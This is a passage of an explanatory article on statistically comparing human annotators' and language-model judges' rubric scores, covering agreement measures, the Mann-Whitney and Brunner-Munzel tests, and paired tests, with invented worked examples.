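# Comparing human and model ratings on multi-criterion rubrics: Mann-Whitney tests, agreement coefficients and criterion-by-criterion comparison

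## Scoring one rubric with people and with a model

A rubric is a guide for scoring work that has no single correct answer, such as a student's essay, a chatbot's reply or a summary of a patient's notes. Teachers and examiners have long used rubrics. Researchers now use them to evaluate AI systems, and increasingly have a large language model do the scoring. Before relying on the model, they usually have people score some of the same work and report how well the two sets of scores match. Scores can match in several ways, and the commonly used statistics measure different ones.

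### Rubrics, criteria and scores

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from education research, in which a rubric is a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of performance at each level. A criterion is one quality that the rater scores separately, such as accuracy or empathy (papers also write "category" or "dimension"). With a holistic rubric, the rater weighs all the qualities together and gives one overall score. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each criterion, so human and model ratings are compared once per criterion.

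Criteria also differ in the type of answer they allow. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish binary criteria (met or not met), ordinal criteria (ordered levels) and nominal criteria (categories without an order). In their test set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, factual accuracy is binary, response length is nominal, and satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity are ordinal.

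Ordinal criteria cause most of the statistical problems. They are usually scored on a Likert-type scale, a short ordered scale that typically runs from 1 to 5. The name comes from Likert's method of measuring attitudes, in which people mark how strongly they agree with each of many statements and the researcher adds up the marks. The numbers were arbitrary from the start. In 1941, *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* defended them on practical grounds, reporting that totals from plain 1-to-5 scoring correlated at .99 with totals from a more laborious weighting.

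That defence concerned totals over many statements, whereas a rubric criterion is a single item. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) explain in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* that the steps on a single item can't be assumed to be equal, because two people may perceive the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" differently. The improvement from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the improvement from 3 to 4. Researchers still disagree about whether such scores may be averaged anyway. The paper cites work in which methods based on averages held up well on ordinal data, and other work in which the same methods produced false positives and distorted the size of differences.

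### Why models rate, and why people check them

Automated raters (also called autoraters, autograders or LLM judges) are attractive mostly because they cost less than human raters. *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used four models to code periods in the political history of twelve countries. About 1,600 calls cost roughly $15 and took a few hours on one laptop. The tasks are different, so these figures don't give a cost ratio, but the gap is large.

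*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the usual course of events through an invented researcher called Florence. She writes a detailed rubric with scores from 1 to 10 and grades 100 answers by hand. This takes too long, so she gives the rubric and a few graded examples to a model. To check whether she can trust the model, she runs it on the 100 answers she has already graded.

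Florence has reason to wonder, because Dubois and colleagues list studies in which automated raters favoured text from their own model or preferred longer answers regardless of quality. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such test for a quality like helpfulness. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct label in such cases. Annotators, the people who score by the rubric, therefore set the standard even though they make mistakes and disagree with each other.

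Omar and colleagues also give a sense of how often a model meets that standard. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets to see whether a panel of annotators would stay about as consistent if the model's label replaced one of theirs. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With the best prompting technique for each model, the count rose to 95 (47%), though this is a generous way to count. Success depended mainly on the task, so a good result on one rubric is weak evidence about another.

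### How the scores are laid out

Every score in such a study carries three labels: the response, the criterion and the rater. In symbols, $x_{icr}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives response $i$ on criterion $c$. Here are three invented replies from a health chatbot, with two criteria and two raters:

| Response | Accuracy: annotator | Accuracy: model | Empathy: annotator | Empathy: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
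| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two raters give nearly the same scores for accuracy, but the model gives the higher score for empathy every time. Each score is labelled by criterion, response and rater, and averaging over any one of these loses the patterns that depend on it.

When both raters score the same responses, as here and in Florence's case, their scores are paired. For each response, the difference on each criterion is the model's score minus the annotator's.

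Sometimes the two raters score different responses. For example, a clinic's staff might grade January's replies while a model grades February's. No reply then has two scores, so researchers can compare the two sets of scores only as a whole, not reply by reply. A gap between the sets could come from the raters or from the replies. Randomly assigning replies to raters prevents systematic differences between the two groups of replies, though not chance ones. If the two sets of scores have no response, rater or other unit in common, they are independent samples, which the Mann-Whitney test (a comparison of two sets of scores by rank) was designed to compare.

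In a third layout, several annotators score each response. The same people may score everything, or each response may go to a different small group, as often happens with crowd workers. In 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, no single fixed group of annotators scored every item.

Paying for a second human rater lets a study measure how much people differ in their scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The Portuguese collection has only one set of human scores per essay, with no record of who gave it, so it cannot be used to measure how far two people would have differed. The English collection has scores from two trained raters for every essay. The two raters differed in overall severity by about 1% of the score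 range, whereas the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models were 15% to 33% apart. The gap between the extremes of eleven raters will nearly always be larger than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations of severity, which is fairer. The models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the trained raters'.

A second or third annotator can also expose a shaky standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators and three models rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement among the models was 0.41, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Among the annotators it was 0.09. Each model followed the average human score only weakly, and the study concludes that the models were consistent with a pattern of their own rather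 than with human judgment. That may well be right. But with human agreement so close to chance, the human average on comprehensiveness was not much of a target. (The annotators did all rank the three experimental settings in the same order, so their scores were not mere noise.)

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that models agree with each other more than with people, on all seven of its sets of ordinal scores. It notes that noisy human labels or an offset common to all the models could produce this pattern. Running one model several times doesn't help with this disagreement. Sunkavalli had every model score every essay at least three times and found that averaging the runs made the scores steadier but not more accurate.

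### Four questions about two raters

With paired scores, a researcher can ask four separate things about an annotator and a model:

- Do they use the same level? If the model's scores are consistently higher or lower, it has a bias, which may appear overall, on one criterion or for one kind of response.
- Do they put the responses in the same order, from worst to best? The degree to which they do is association, whatever level of scores each one uses.
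- Do they have the same spread, or does one rater crowd the scores together while the other uses the whole scale?
- Do they give the same score to the same response? This is agreement.

Perfect agreement on every response also settles the other three questions. Without it, we can infer very little about the others from a yes to one. For example, a rater who gives every response a 3 has the same average score as one who gives half of them a 1 and half a 5, but a very different spread.

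*Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) distinguishes agreement on order from agreement on scores, using three hypothetical judges who rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. In one case, the second judge always scores two points above the first, and the third two points above the second. Their scores have the same order and spread, but no two judges ever give a counsellor the same score. Similar scores don't guarantee a common order either. In another case, the judges give nearly everyone similar scores, all between 3 and 5, but order the counsellors differently because the counsellors differ so little.

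A person and a model can prefer the same items but differ on how far apart the items are. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person and one model rated 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained raw source code that software had reconstructed from a compiled program, and the same code after a language model had tidied it. Both raters preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair, but the model reported a gap 2.8 times larger. On the clarity of names, the person's averages were 2.05 for raw code and 4.60 for tidied code, while the model's were 1.10 and 4.65, so almost all of their disagreement was about the raw code. With only one human rater, we can't tell which of them was wrong.

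Agreement can also be measured strictly, by counting exact matches, or leniently, by counting ratings within one step of each other, and a paper could report either as "agreement". On the four ordinal criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the model matched the reference label exactly for 38% to 58% of conversations, depending on the criterion, and came within one step of it for 85% to 93%.

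Many older sources use "reliability" to mean whether raters can tell responses apart, but writers often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, according to *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a protocol for a review of health and educational measurement. Correlation coefficients mainly measure whether raters put responses in a similar order, while coefficients of the kappa family are meant to measure agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found correlations between models and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, and recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

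### Ten responses on one criterion

In an invented example that illustrates the four questions, an annotator and two models, A and B, score the same ten responses on one criterion, from 1 to 5.

| Response | Annotator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
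| 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Model B scores every response exactly one point higher than the annotator does, so its scores have the same order and spread as the annotator's but never match them exactly. Someone who only wants to find the best responses can use Model B's scores without correcting them. But if every response with a score of 4 or more passes, six pass with Model B's scores and only three with the annotator's.

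Real models often resemble Model B. Sunkavalli's twelve models all correlated moderately with human scores on the Portuguese essays (.47 to .56), yet their levels differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Such a fault can sometimes be corrected by scoring a sample by hand, finding the model's offset from the human scores and subtracting it. In Sunkavalli's tests, 30 to 100 hand-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar correction, but only where the annotators agree among themselves, since otherwise there is no stable human score to correct towards. The offset must also be much the same for every response, which it was not for the decompiled code. Even Model B stays one point above the annotator only because the annotator never gives a 5, the highest score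 on the scale.

Model A has a worse fault, which is also harder to notice. It gives the same set of scores as the annotator (two 1s, two 2s, three 3s and three 4s), so its average and spread match the annotator's exactly, but it assigns those scores to the responses in nearly the reverse order. With a pass mark of 4, it passes three responses, as the annotator does, but all three are among the four that the annotator scored lowest. It matches the annotator's score on responses 5 and 6, so a researcher who counted only exact matches would prefer it to Model B.

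A real model is unlikely to reverse a rubric's scores. It could more plausibly learn how often each score usually occurs, but have little ability to tell which responses deserve which score. The model and the annotator would then have the same distribution of scores, and would also match on any other summary that ignores which score belongs to which response.

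## What the Mann-Whitney test measures and when it fits

The Mann-Whitney test compares two independent samples by counting how often a score from one sample is higher than a score from the other. It uses only the order of the scores, so it suits Likert-type scales, whose steps may be unequal. Of the four questions about two raters, it addresses only the one about level. It can't show whether the raters rank responses in the same order or give the same response the same score.

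*Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) uses an invented trial of a depression therapy to show the advantage of relying on order. The therapy and control groups have 10,000 patients each, and each patient has one of four outcomes, from "no improvement" to "symptom-free". If the outcomes are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t-test (which compares averages) finds no difference between the groups. If the lowest outcome is coded 0 instead of 1, the t-test favours the therapy, with p = .005. The Mann-Whitney test gives p above .999 under both codings, because the recoding doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

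### From pairs of scores to a p-value

Mann and Whitney (1947) introduced the statistic U in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*. Frank Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test two years earlier, so the test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum or Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test. Suppose there are $m$ annotator scores, $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and $n$ model scores, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Pairing every model score with every annotator score gives $mn$ pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the model's score is higher.

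Mann and Whitney assumed continuous measurements, where exact ties have zero probability. Rubric scores tie all the time. Hemelrijk (1952), in *Note on Wilcoxon's Two-Sample Test When Ties Are Present*, extended the definition so that a tied pair counts as half:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(y_j, x_i), \qquad S(y,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & y > x \\ \tfrac12 & y = x \\ 0 & y < x \end{cases}$$

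The test then needs a null hypothesis, a statement of what "no difference" would mean. In the original version, both sets come from the same distribution. Neither side then has an advantage, so U averages $mn/2$, and without ties its variance is $mn(m+n+1)/12$. Hemelrijk showed that ties make the variance smaller. His formula can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{mn}{12}\left[(N+1) - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N(N-1)}\right],$$

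where $N = m + n$ and $t$ is the number of scores, from both sets together, at each level of the scale. The distance of U from its expected value, in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(U)}}.$$

The test uses a normal curve to convert z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Mann and Whitney found that U's distribution was almost normal once each sample had eight scores, and programs such as R and JMP use the normal approximation automatically, according to *On Integer partitions* (2024).

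Dividing U by $mn$ gives the probability of superiority, the chance that a random model score exceeds a random annotator score, with ties counted as half. Karch explains it as a contest in which every model score is compared with every annotator score. The higher score earns its side one point, a tie earns each side half a point, and the probability of superiority is the model's share of the points. A value of 0.5 means neither side tends to score higher. Papers also report this quantity as the AUC (the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve) or convert it to Cliff's delta, which is twice the probability minus one and ranges from −1 to 1.

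### The ten responses again

Model B scores each of the ten responses one point higher than the annotator does. The annotator's scores are two 1s, two 2s, three 3s and three 4s.

| Model B's score | Times given | Annotator scores below it | Annotator scores equal to it | Points for each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 8.5 | 25.5 |
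| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

U is therefore 72.5 out of a possible 100, and the probability of superiority is 0.725. The twenty scores consist of two 1s, four 2s, five 3s, six 4s and three 5s, so $\sum(t^3 - t)$ is 420. The variance is $\frac{100}{12}\left(21 - \frac{420}{380}\right)$, or about 165.8, compared with 175 without the correction for ties. The standard deviation is about 12.9, z is 22.5/12.9, or 1.75, and p is about 0.08.

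The difference between the annotator and the model is therefore not significant at the usual 5% threshold, even though the model scores every response one point higher. U doesn't depend on which response received which score, so the test treats all the variation in the annotator's scores, which range from 1 to 4, as noise. But the model's scores rise and fall with the annotator's. The sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test make use of this because they work on the ten differences between paired scores.

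Model A gives the same set of scores as the annotator, but in nearly the reverse order. Each side gets half the points, so U is 50, z is 0 and p is 1. The result would be the same if Model A had assigned its ten scores in any other order.

A researcher who read a high p-value as a sign of a good match would therefore prefer Model A, which ranks the worst responses near the top, to Model B, which ranks them all correctly. A high p-value isn't even evidence that two raters score at the same level, since a small study can miss a large difference. Showing that a difference is small requires an equivalence test.

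### What the null hypothesis can be

It matters what a researcher concludes from a small p-value, and the answer isn't fixed by the arithmetic. Fay and Proschan (2010) point out in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that one and the same decision rule can go with several sets of hypotheses and assumptions, which they call perspectives. Karch describes three that apply to ordinal scores:

- *Equal distributions.* The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores come from identical distributions.
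- *Equal medians.* The null hypothesis is that the middle score is the same in both.
- *Stochastic equality.* The null hypothesis is that a random score from one set is as likely to be higher than a random score from the other as to be lower, which makes the probability of superiority 0.5.

The test requires independent observations. If the two sets of ratings have the same distribution, independence is enough to keep the false positive rate at 5%. But the test misses many differences between distributions. Suppose an annotator gives half the responses a 1 and half a 5, while a model gives every response a 3. The annotator's rating is then higher in half of the pairwise comparisons and lower in the other half, so no amount of data will make the test detect the difference reliably.

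The test needs a further assumption, called exchangeability, when it is used to test for equal medians or stochastic equality. The two distributions must be identical if the null hypothesis is true. Karch thinks this rarely holds in psychology, where groups often differ in spread without differing in average. It is no more plausible for a person and a language model, because one may well use more of the scale than the other.

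Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test actually addresses the hypothesis of stochastic equality, contrary to what textbooks say. He simulated 10,000 pairs of samples, with 1,000 values per sample, from two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The probability of superiority averaged 0.50001, almost exactly the 0.5 expected for identical distributions. He also cites Van Dantzig's 1951 proof that, given enough data, the test will detect any probability of superiority other than 0.5 and, at sufficiently small significance levels, will not reliably detect any other difference between distributions.

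This seems right about what the test can detect, but it doesn't make the p-values correct. In Grendár's simulation, the estimated probability of superiority had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas the usual formula gives 0.0129 for two samples of 1,000. Using that formula on such data, a researcher would reject a true hypothesis of stochastic equality slightly more than 10% of the time, about double the intended rate. Grendár derives a different variance for this situation. *How do my distributions differ?* wrongly describes the Mann-Whitney test of stochastic equality as needing no assumptions about the distributions.

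### The median misreading

Hart (2001) warned in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* that the test is not strictly a comparison of medians and that differences in spread can matter. Many guides describe it as a comparison of medians, including the later *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several counterexamples to this description, some from real data, and recommends reporting the probability of superiority instead of medians.

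In one of Karch's examples, which has the same four outcomes as his depression trial, 40% of control patients have no improvement and 60% have slight improvement, while 60% of treated patients have slight improvement and 40% are free of symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups. But a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse, so the probability of superiority, counting each tie as half, is 0.82. A Mann-Whitney test on a reasonably sized sample would give a tiny p-value, but it would be false to report that "the medians differed".

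Karch also simulated two populations with equal medians but differently shaped distributions. As the samples grew, the share of tests that rejected the null hypothesis rose towards 100%. In such cases, anyone who interprets the test as a comparison of medians is more likely to conclude wrongly that the medians differ when the samples are larger.

*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that the Mann-Whitney test does test for equal medians in one case, when two distributions differ only in location, so that one is a copy of the other moved up or down. Such a shift is hard to get on a 1-to-5 scale. It happens with Model B only because the annotator never gives a 5. Any 5s could not move any higher, so the shape of the distribution would change. Medians are also coarse on such a short scale. Two raters could both have a median of 4 even if one of them gives far more 5s.

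Mann-Whitney comparisons among three or more raters can form a cycle. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, gives the example of three groups of values, (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). If each value in one group is paired with each value in another, the second group has the higher value in 5 of 9 pairs with the first, the third in 5 of 9 with the second, and the first in 5 of 9 with the third. So a study that compares each pair of raters, such as an annotator and two models, can't always rank them from harshest to most lenient, whereas averages always give a ranking.

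### Unequal spread and the Brunner-Munzel test

Oku explains why unequal spread makes the p-value inaccurate. If one set of values lies between −1 and 1 and the other between −100 and 100, the narrow set will occupy the middle of the combined ranking and the wide set the two ends. The variance formula for U assumes that every set of ranks is equally likely, so it gives the wrong variance here.

The test can reject too often or too rarely. Karch simulated two normal populations with the same mean, one with four times the variance of the other, and made one sample twice as large as the other. The test rejected the true hypothesis of stochastic equality about 9% of the time, and larger samples didn't lower that rate. Karch describes the larger sample as the more variable one, but Grendár's variance formula gives about 9% only if the smaller sample is more variable, and about 3% if the larger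 one is. The inflated rate is the main concern when comparing human and model ratings. Model scores are much cheaper, so a study may have 1,000 of them and only 100 human scores. If the model's scores also cluster in the middle of the scale, the smaller human sample is the more variable one.

The same thing can happen with equal sample sizes if the spreads are different enough. Suppose the model that always gives a 3 scores 50 responses, and an annotator scores 50 others, giving each a 1 or a 5 with equal probability. The probability of superiority in the sample is the annotator's share of 1s. Its true standard deviation is 0.071, but the Mann-Whitney formula gives about 0.053, so a test at the 5% level rejects about 12% of the time.

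The Brunner-Munzel test, which Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel published in 2000, keeps the probability of superiority and replaces the variance. For each model score, the researcher works out the share of annotator scores below it, with ties as half. For each annotator score, the researcher works out the share of model scores below it in the same way. If we call the first set of shares $p_j$ and the second $q_i$, and write $\hat\theta$ for the observed probability of superiority, the test statistic is

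$$W = \frac{\hat\theta - \tfrac12}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}.$$

The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the two variances separately, so it doesn't assume that the two sets have the same spread. It differs from the Mann-Whitney test much as Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, differs from Student's. In the example with the 1s and 5s, the Brunner-Munzel test would reject about 6.5% of the time instead of 12%.

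The Brunner-Munzel test also yields a confidence interval for the probability of superiority. The Mann-Whitney test can't, as *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) explains, because its variance is right only when the two distributions are equal. For Model B, W is 2.00, p is about 0.06, and a simple 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.96. The interval is more informative than the p-value alone because it includes both no difference and a very large one. But like the Mann-Whitney test, the Brunner-Munzel test ignores pairing, so it also misses Model B's constant offset.

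Karch argues for making Brunner-Munzel the default test, based on a simulation designed to resemble psychological data. The Brunner-Munzel false positive rate never exceeded 6%, and with at least 50 observations in the first group it stayed between 4.90% and 5.16%. The Mann-Whitney rate fell outside 4% to 6% in about 16% of the conditions. Even in the largest samples, with 150 observations in the first group, it ranged from 3.2% to 10.2%.

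The more robust Brunner-Munzel test lost very little power, the chance of detecting a real difference, although robustness often reduces it. In conditions that met the Mann-Whitney test's assumptions, the power of the two tests differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. Brunner-Munzel had up to 4 points more power for symmetric distributions, while Mann-Whitney usually had more for skewed ones, by as much as 10 points. Karch would keep Mann-Whitney for skewed data that a researcher has good reason to think exchangeable. He advises against choosing between the tests by running a preliminary test of the assumptions, because that distorts the main test's error rates.

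I expect Karch's general rule to apply to comparisons of human and model ratings. Rubric scores are often skewed, with most responses near the top of the scale, so this exception could matter, but skewness alone isn't enough to meet it.

In Oku's simulations, the ordinary Brunner-Munzel test rejected the null hypothesis too often when samples were very small. He suggests a permutation version if either group has fewer than about 10 observations. This version shuffles the scores between the groups many times and compares the observed W with the W from each shuffle. He also describes a newer test, C², which improved on Brunner-Munzel under a broad range of conditions with at least 15 observations per group, though common statistical packages may take some time to include it.

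### Designs that suit the test

The Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests both fit designs with two unrelated sets of scores. *Choosing statistical test* gives the standard rule, which is to use Mann-Whitney for unpaired samples of ordinal data and a signed-rank or sign test for paired ones. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) measures how a model's labels change when only the name in a sentence changes. It also uses Mann-Whitney for unmatched samples and Wilcoxon's test for matched ones.

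The Mann-Whitney test applies most directly when a researcher randomly divides the responses, giving one part to annotators and the other to the model. This is seldom the best design, because the model can usually score the responses the annotators scored too, which gives paired scores. The test is more useful when this is impossible, for example because those responses are lost or confidential. In that case, the responses may not have been randomly divided, and a gap between human and model scores could come from differences between the two sets of responses.

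The Mann-Whitney test also suits comparisons between two separate groups of annotators. For example, half the annotators might see the model's score before giving their own, while the other half don't. Each annotator contributes one number, such as their average score over a set of responses that everyone rates.

The test can also show whether a model's bias depends on the kind of reply. Suppose that an annotator and a model have both scored six long replies and six short ones. The model's score minus the annotator's is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 for the long replies and −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the short ones. The scores are paired within each reply, but the test can compare the two sets of differences because they come from different replies. The long replies get 28.5 of 36 points, a probability of superiority of 0.79, which suggests that the model is more generous to long replies (though with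 so few replies p is about 0.07). Subtracting scores assumes that a one-point gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which gives up part of the advantage of working with ranks. Because the same annotator scored both sets, the result describes the model only in comparison with that annotator.

### The peer-review trial

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of the test on Likert-type scores, although both groups of raters are human. The organisers of a 2022 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence randomly assigned reviewers and papers to either named discussions, where reviewers could see each other's names, or anonymous ones. Afterwards, 64 reviewers from the named discussions and 68 from the anonymous ones rated five statements, such as "I felt comfortable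 expressing my own opinion", on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Each reviewer belonged to only one condition and answered each question once, so the answers could not be paired. For each question, Rastogi and colleagues calculated U by comparing each of the 64 answers in one group with each of the 68 in the other, counting ties as half. To get a p-value, they shuffled the answers between the two groups 100,000 times and recalculated U after each shuffle. Shuffling imitates the original random assignment, because if anonymity made no difference to anyone's answers, every division of the 132 answers into groups of 64 and 68 would have been equally likely. This method needs no normal approximation and handles ties automatically.

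None of the five questions showed a significant difference. U divided by the number of pairs was between 0.43 and 0.48, and the p-values were between 0.33 and 0.97. Random assignment made the invited groups comparable, but only about 23% of people responded, so those who answered may still have differed between the conditions.

Rastogi and colleagues define U as the smaller of the two sides' points, so it can't exceed half the total and doesn't show which side scored higher. On comfort in expressing opinions, the named group averaged higher (4.10 against 3.85), and the reported value is 0.43. On whether other reviewers put in effort, the anonymous group averaged higher (3.37 against 3.17), but the value is still below half, at 0.46. A study of human and model scores should fix the direction in advance, for instance by always counting the model's wins.

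The definition of U also affects the p-values. When U is the smaller count, only a low value indicates a difference, but the trial's formula doubles whichever tail of the shuffled values is rarer. For the question about comfort, the ordinary two-sided p-value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.33. None of the five p-values could be lower than about 0.16, so the conclusion doesn't change.

### Paired scores

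The more common mistake is to apply the test to scores that an annotator and a model gave to the same responses. These scores are usually correlated, because a good response tends to get a high score from both. The variance formula for U assumes no correlation. If the two raters have the same distribution of scores and a rank correlation of $\rho$, the true variance of U in a large sample is about $1 - \rho$ times what the formula gives.

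With a correlation of 0.5, close to what Sunkavalli found between models and human scores on the Portuguese essays, the true variance is half the assumed one. A test that should reject 5% of the time when there is no difference in fact rejects about 0.6% of the time. It might seem safe to have so few false positives, but the price is that real biases go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same small bias, the Mann-Whitney test needs about 1.7 times as many responses as a test that uses the pairing. At a correlation of 0.8 it needs about 3.5 times as many. And in a validation study, failing to notice a bias is the more harmful mistake, because researchers take the result as permission to use the model. (If the raters' scores are negatively correlated, the true variance is larger than the formula gives and false positives become too frequent, but a model like that has bigger problems.)

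Some studies have both paired and unpaired scores, because the annotator and the model score some responses in common and others alone. *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (Amro, Konietschke and Pauly, 2018) proposes a way to use all of these scores. The method applies a rank test for paired scores to the complete pairs and a Mann-Whitney or Brunner-Munzel test to the rest, and rejects the null hypothesis only if both tests reject. Because the two parts are independent, each test can use a more lenient threshold. If each threshold is 22%, the chance that both tests wrongly reject is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. The method assumes that scores are missing completely at random, which would be false if, say, annotators had skipped the hardest responses.

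### Stacked ratings

When several annotators score the same response, their scores partly repeat the same information. The Mann-Whitney test's variance formula does not adjust for this overlap, so pooling the scores from three annotators on 100 responses treats them as 300 separate observations.

Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated sets of responses, with three annotators per response, and scores for the same response have a rank correlation of 0.5. The true variance of U is about twice what the formula gives, so the test rejects about 17% of the time when it should reject 5%. With ten annotators per response, it rejects about 40% of the time. The problem is worse with repeated runs of one model, because their scores usually resemble each other more than different people's scores do.

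In *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement Capabilities*, Liu (2023) re-estimates the uncertainty for dependent responses in online shopping with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. For rubric scores, the simplest way to handle dependence is to average the scores for each response before testing. To keep the individual scores, a researcher can instead shuffle or resample whole responses, so that scores for the same response stay together.

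Rastogi and colleagues' trial contains an example of each practice. They had a language model rate the politeness of 1,125 discussion posts from 1 to 5. The model rated each post 60 times, with ten runs of each of six prompt arrangements, and they averaged the ratings into one score per post rather than stacking the runs. They also compared senior reviewers' posts only with those of other senior reviewers, and junior with junior, because seniority affected how often people posted. But their permutation test shuffled individual posts between the conditions, although the trial had randomly assigned reviewers and papers. Some reviewers may have written several posts in a similar tone, and posts in one discussion may influence each other. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.72), so a false positive is not a concern here, but this possible dependence between posts would have made a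 p-value of 0.03 hard to interpret.

Stacking three annotators' scores and comparing them with a model's scores on the same responses combines both mistakes. Ignoring the correlation among annotators makes p-values too small, while ignoring the correlation between annotators and model makes them too large. If these correlations are all about equal, the second effect is larger and the p-values are too large overall. They are too small only if the model's correlation with the annotators is less than a third of the annotators' correlation with each other. Readers can't tell from the p-value alone which case applies.

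The right unit of analysis also depends on whom the conclusion is about. With one score per response, a study can compare a particular model with a particular panel of annotators. To generalize to models and people, it needs a sample of each, with one average rating per rater. These samples are usually tiny. With three annotators and three models, there are only 20 ways to divide the six averages into two groups of three, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, even if every model's average rating is higher than every annotator's.

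## Testing for a consistent difference on the same responses

Three standard tests for paired scores use the difference on each response, the model's score minus the annotator's. Taking differences removes much of the variation between good and poor responses, which would otherwise count as noise. The sign test uses only the direction of the differences, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks them by size, and the paired t-test uses the sizes themselves. All three test whether the model tends to score higher or lower than the annotator, and all assume that the responses are independent.

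We can compare them using a third invented model, Model C, whose differences from the annotator on ten responses are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 2 and 2.

### The sign test

The researcher counts the responses on which the model's score is higher and those on which it is lower, and drops the ones where the scores are equal. The null hypothesis is that when the two scores differ, either one is equally likely to be the higher. Each remaining response is then like a coin toss. If $m$ responses remain and $k$ is the smaller of the two counts, the exact two-sided p-value is

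$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\frac{1}{2^m},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Model B scores all ten responses higher than the annotator does. If each were equally likely to give the higher score, the chance of this would be 1/1,024, and doubling it to include the opposite result gives p = 0.002. The Mann-Whitney test gave p of about 0.08 for the same scores. Model C scores higher on six of the seven responses where it and the annotator differ, giving p = 0.125. With only five non-zero differences, the lowest possible p is 2/32, or about 0.06, so a significant result at the 5% level needs at least six.

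Like the Mann-Whitney test, the sign test assumes nothing about the size of the steps between scores, so it suits Likert-type ratings. However, it counts a four-point gap the same as a one-point gap.

Dropping the zeros matters more on a short scale, where two raters often give the same score. Suppose a model matches the annotator on 85 of 100 responses, scores higher on 12 and lower on 3. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.035, the same as for 15 responses with no matches. A study using this test should therefore report how many zeros it dropped.

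### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The signed-rank test also starts by dropping the zeros. The researcher ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives tied differences the average of the ranks they cover. The test statistic is the sum of the ranks that belong to positive differences:

$$W^{+} = \sum_{i:\,D_i > 0} R_i.$$

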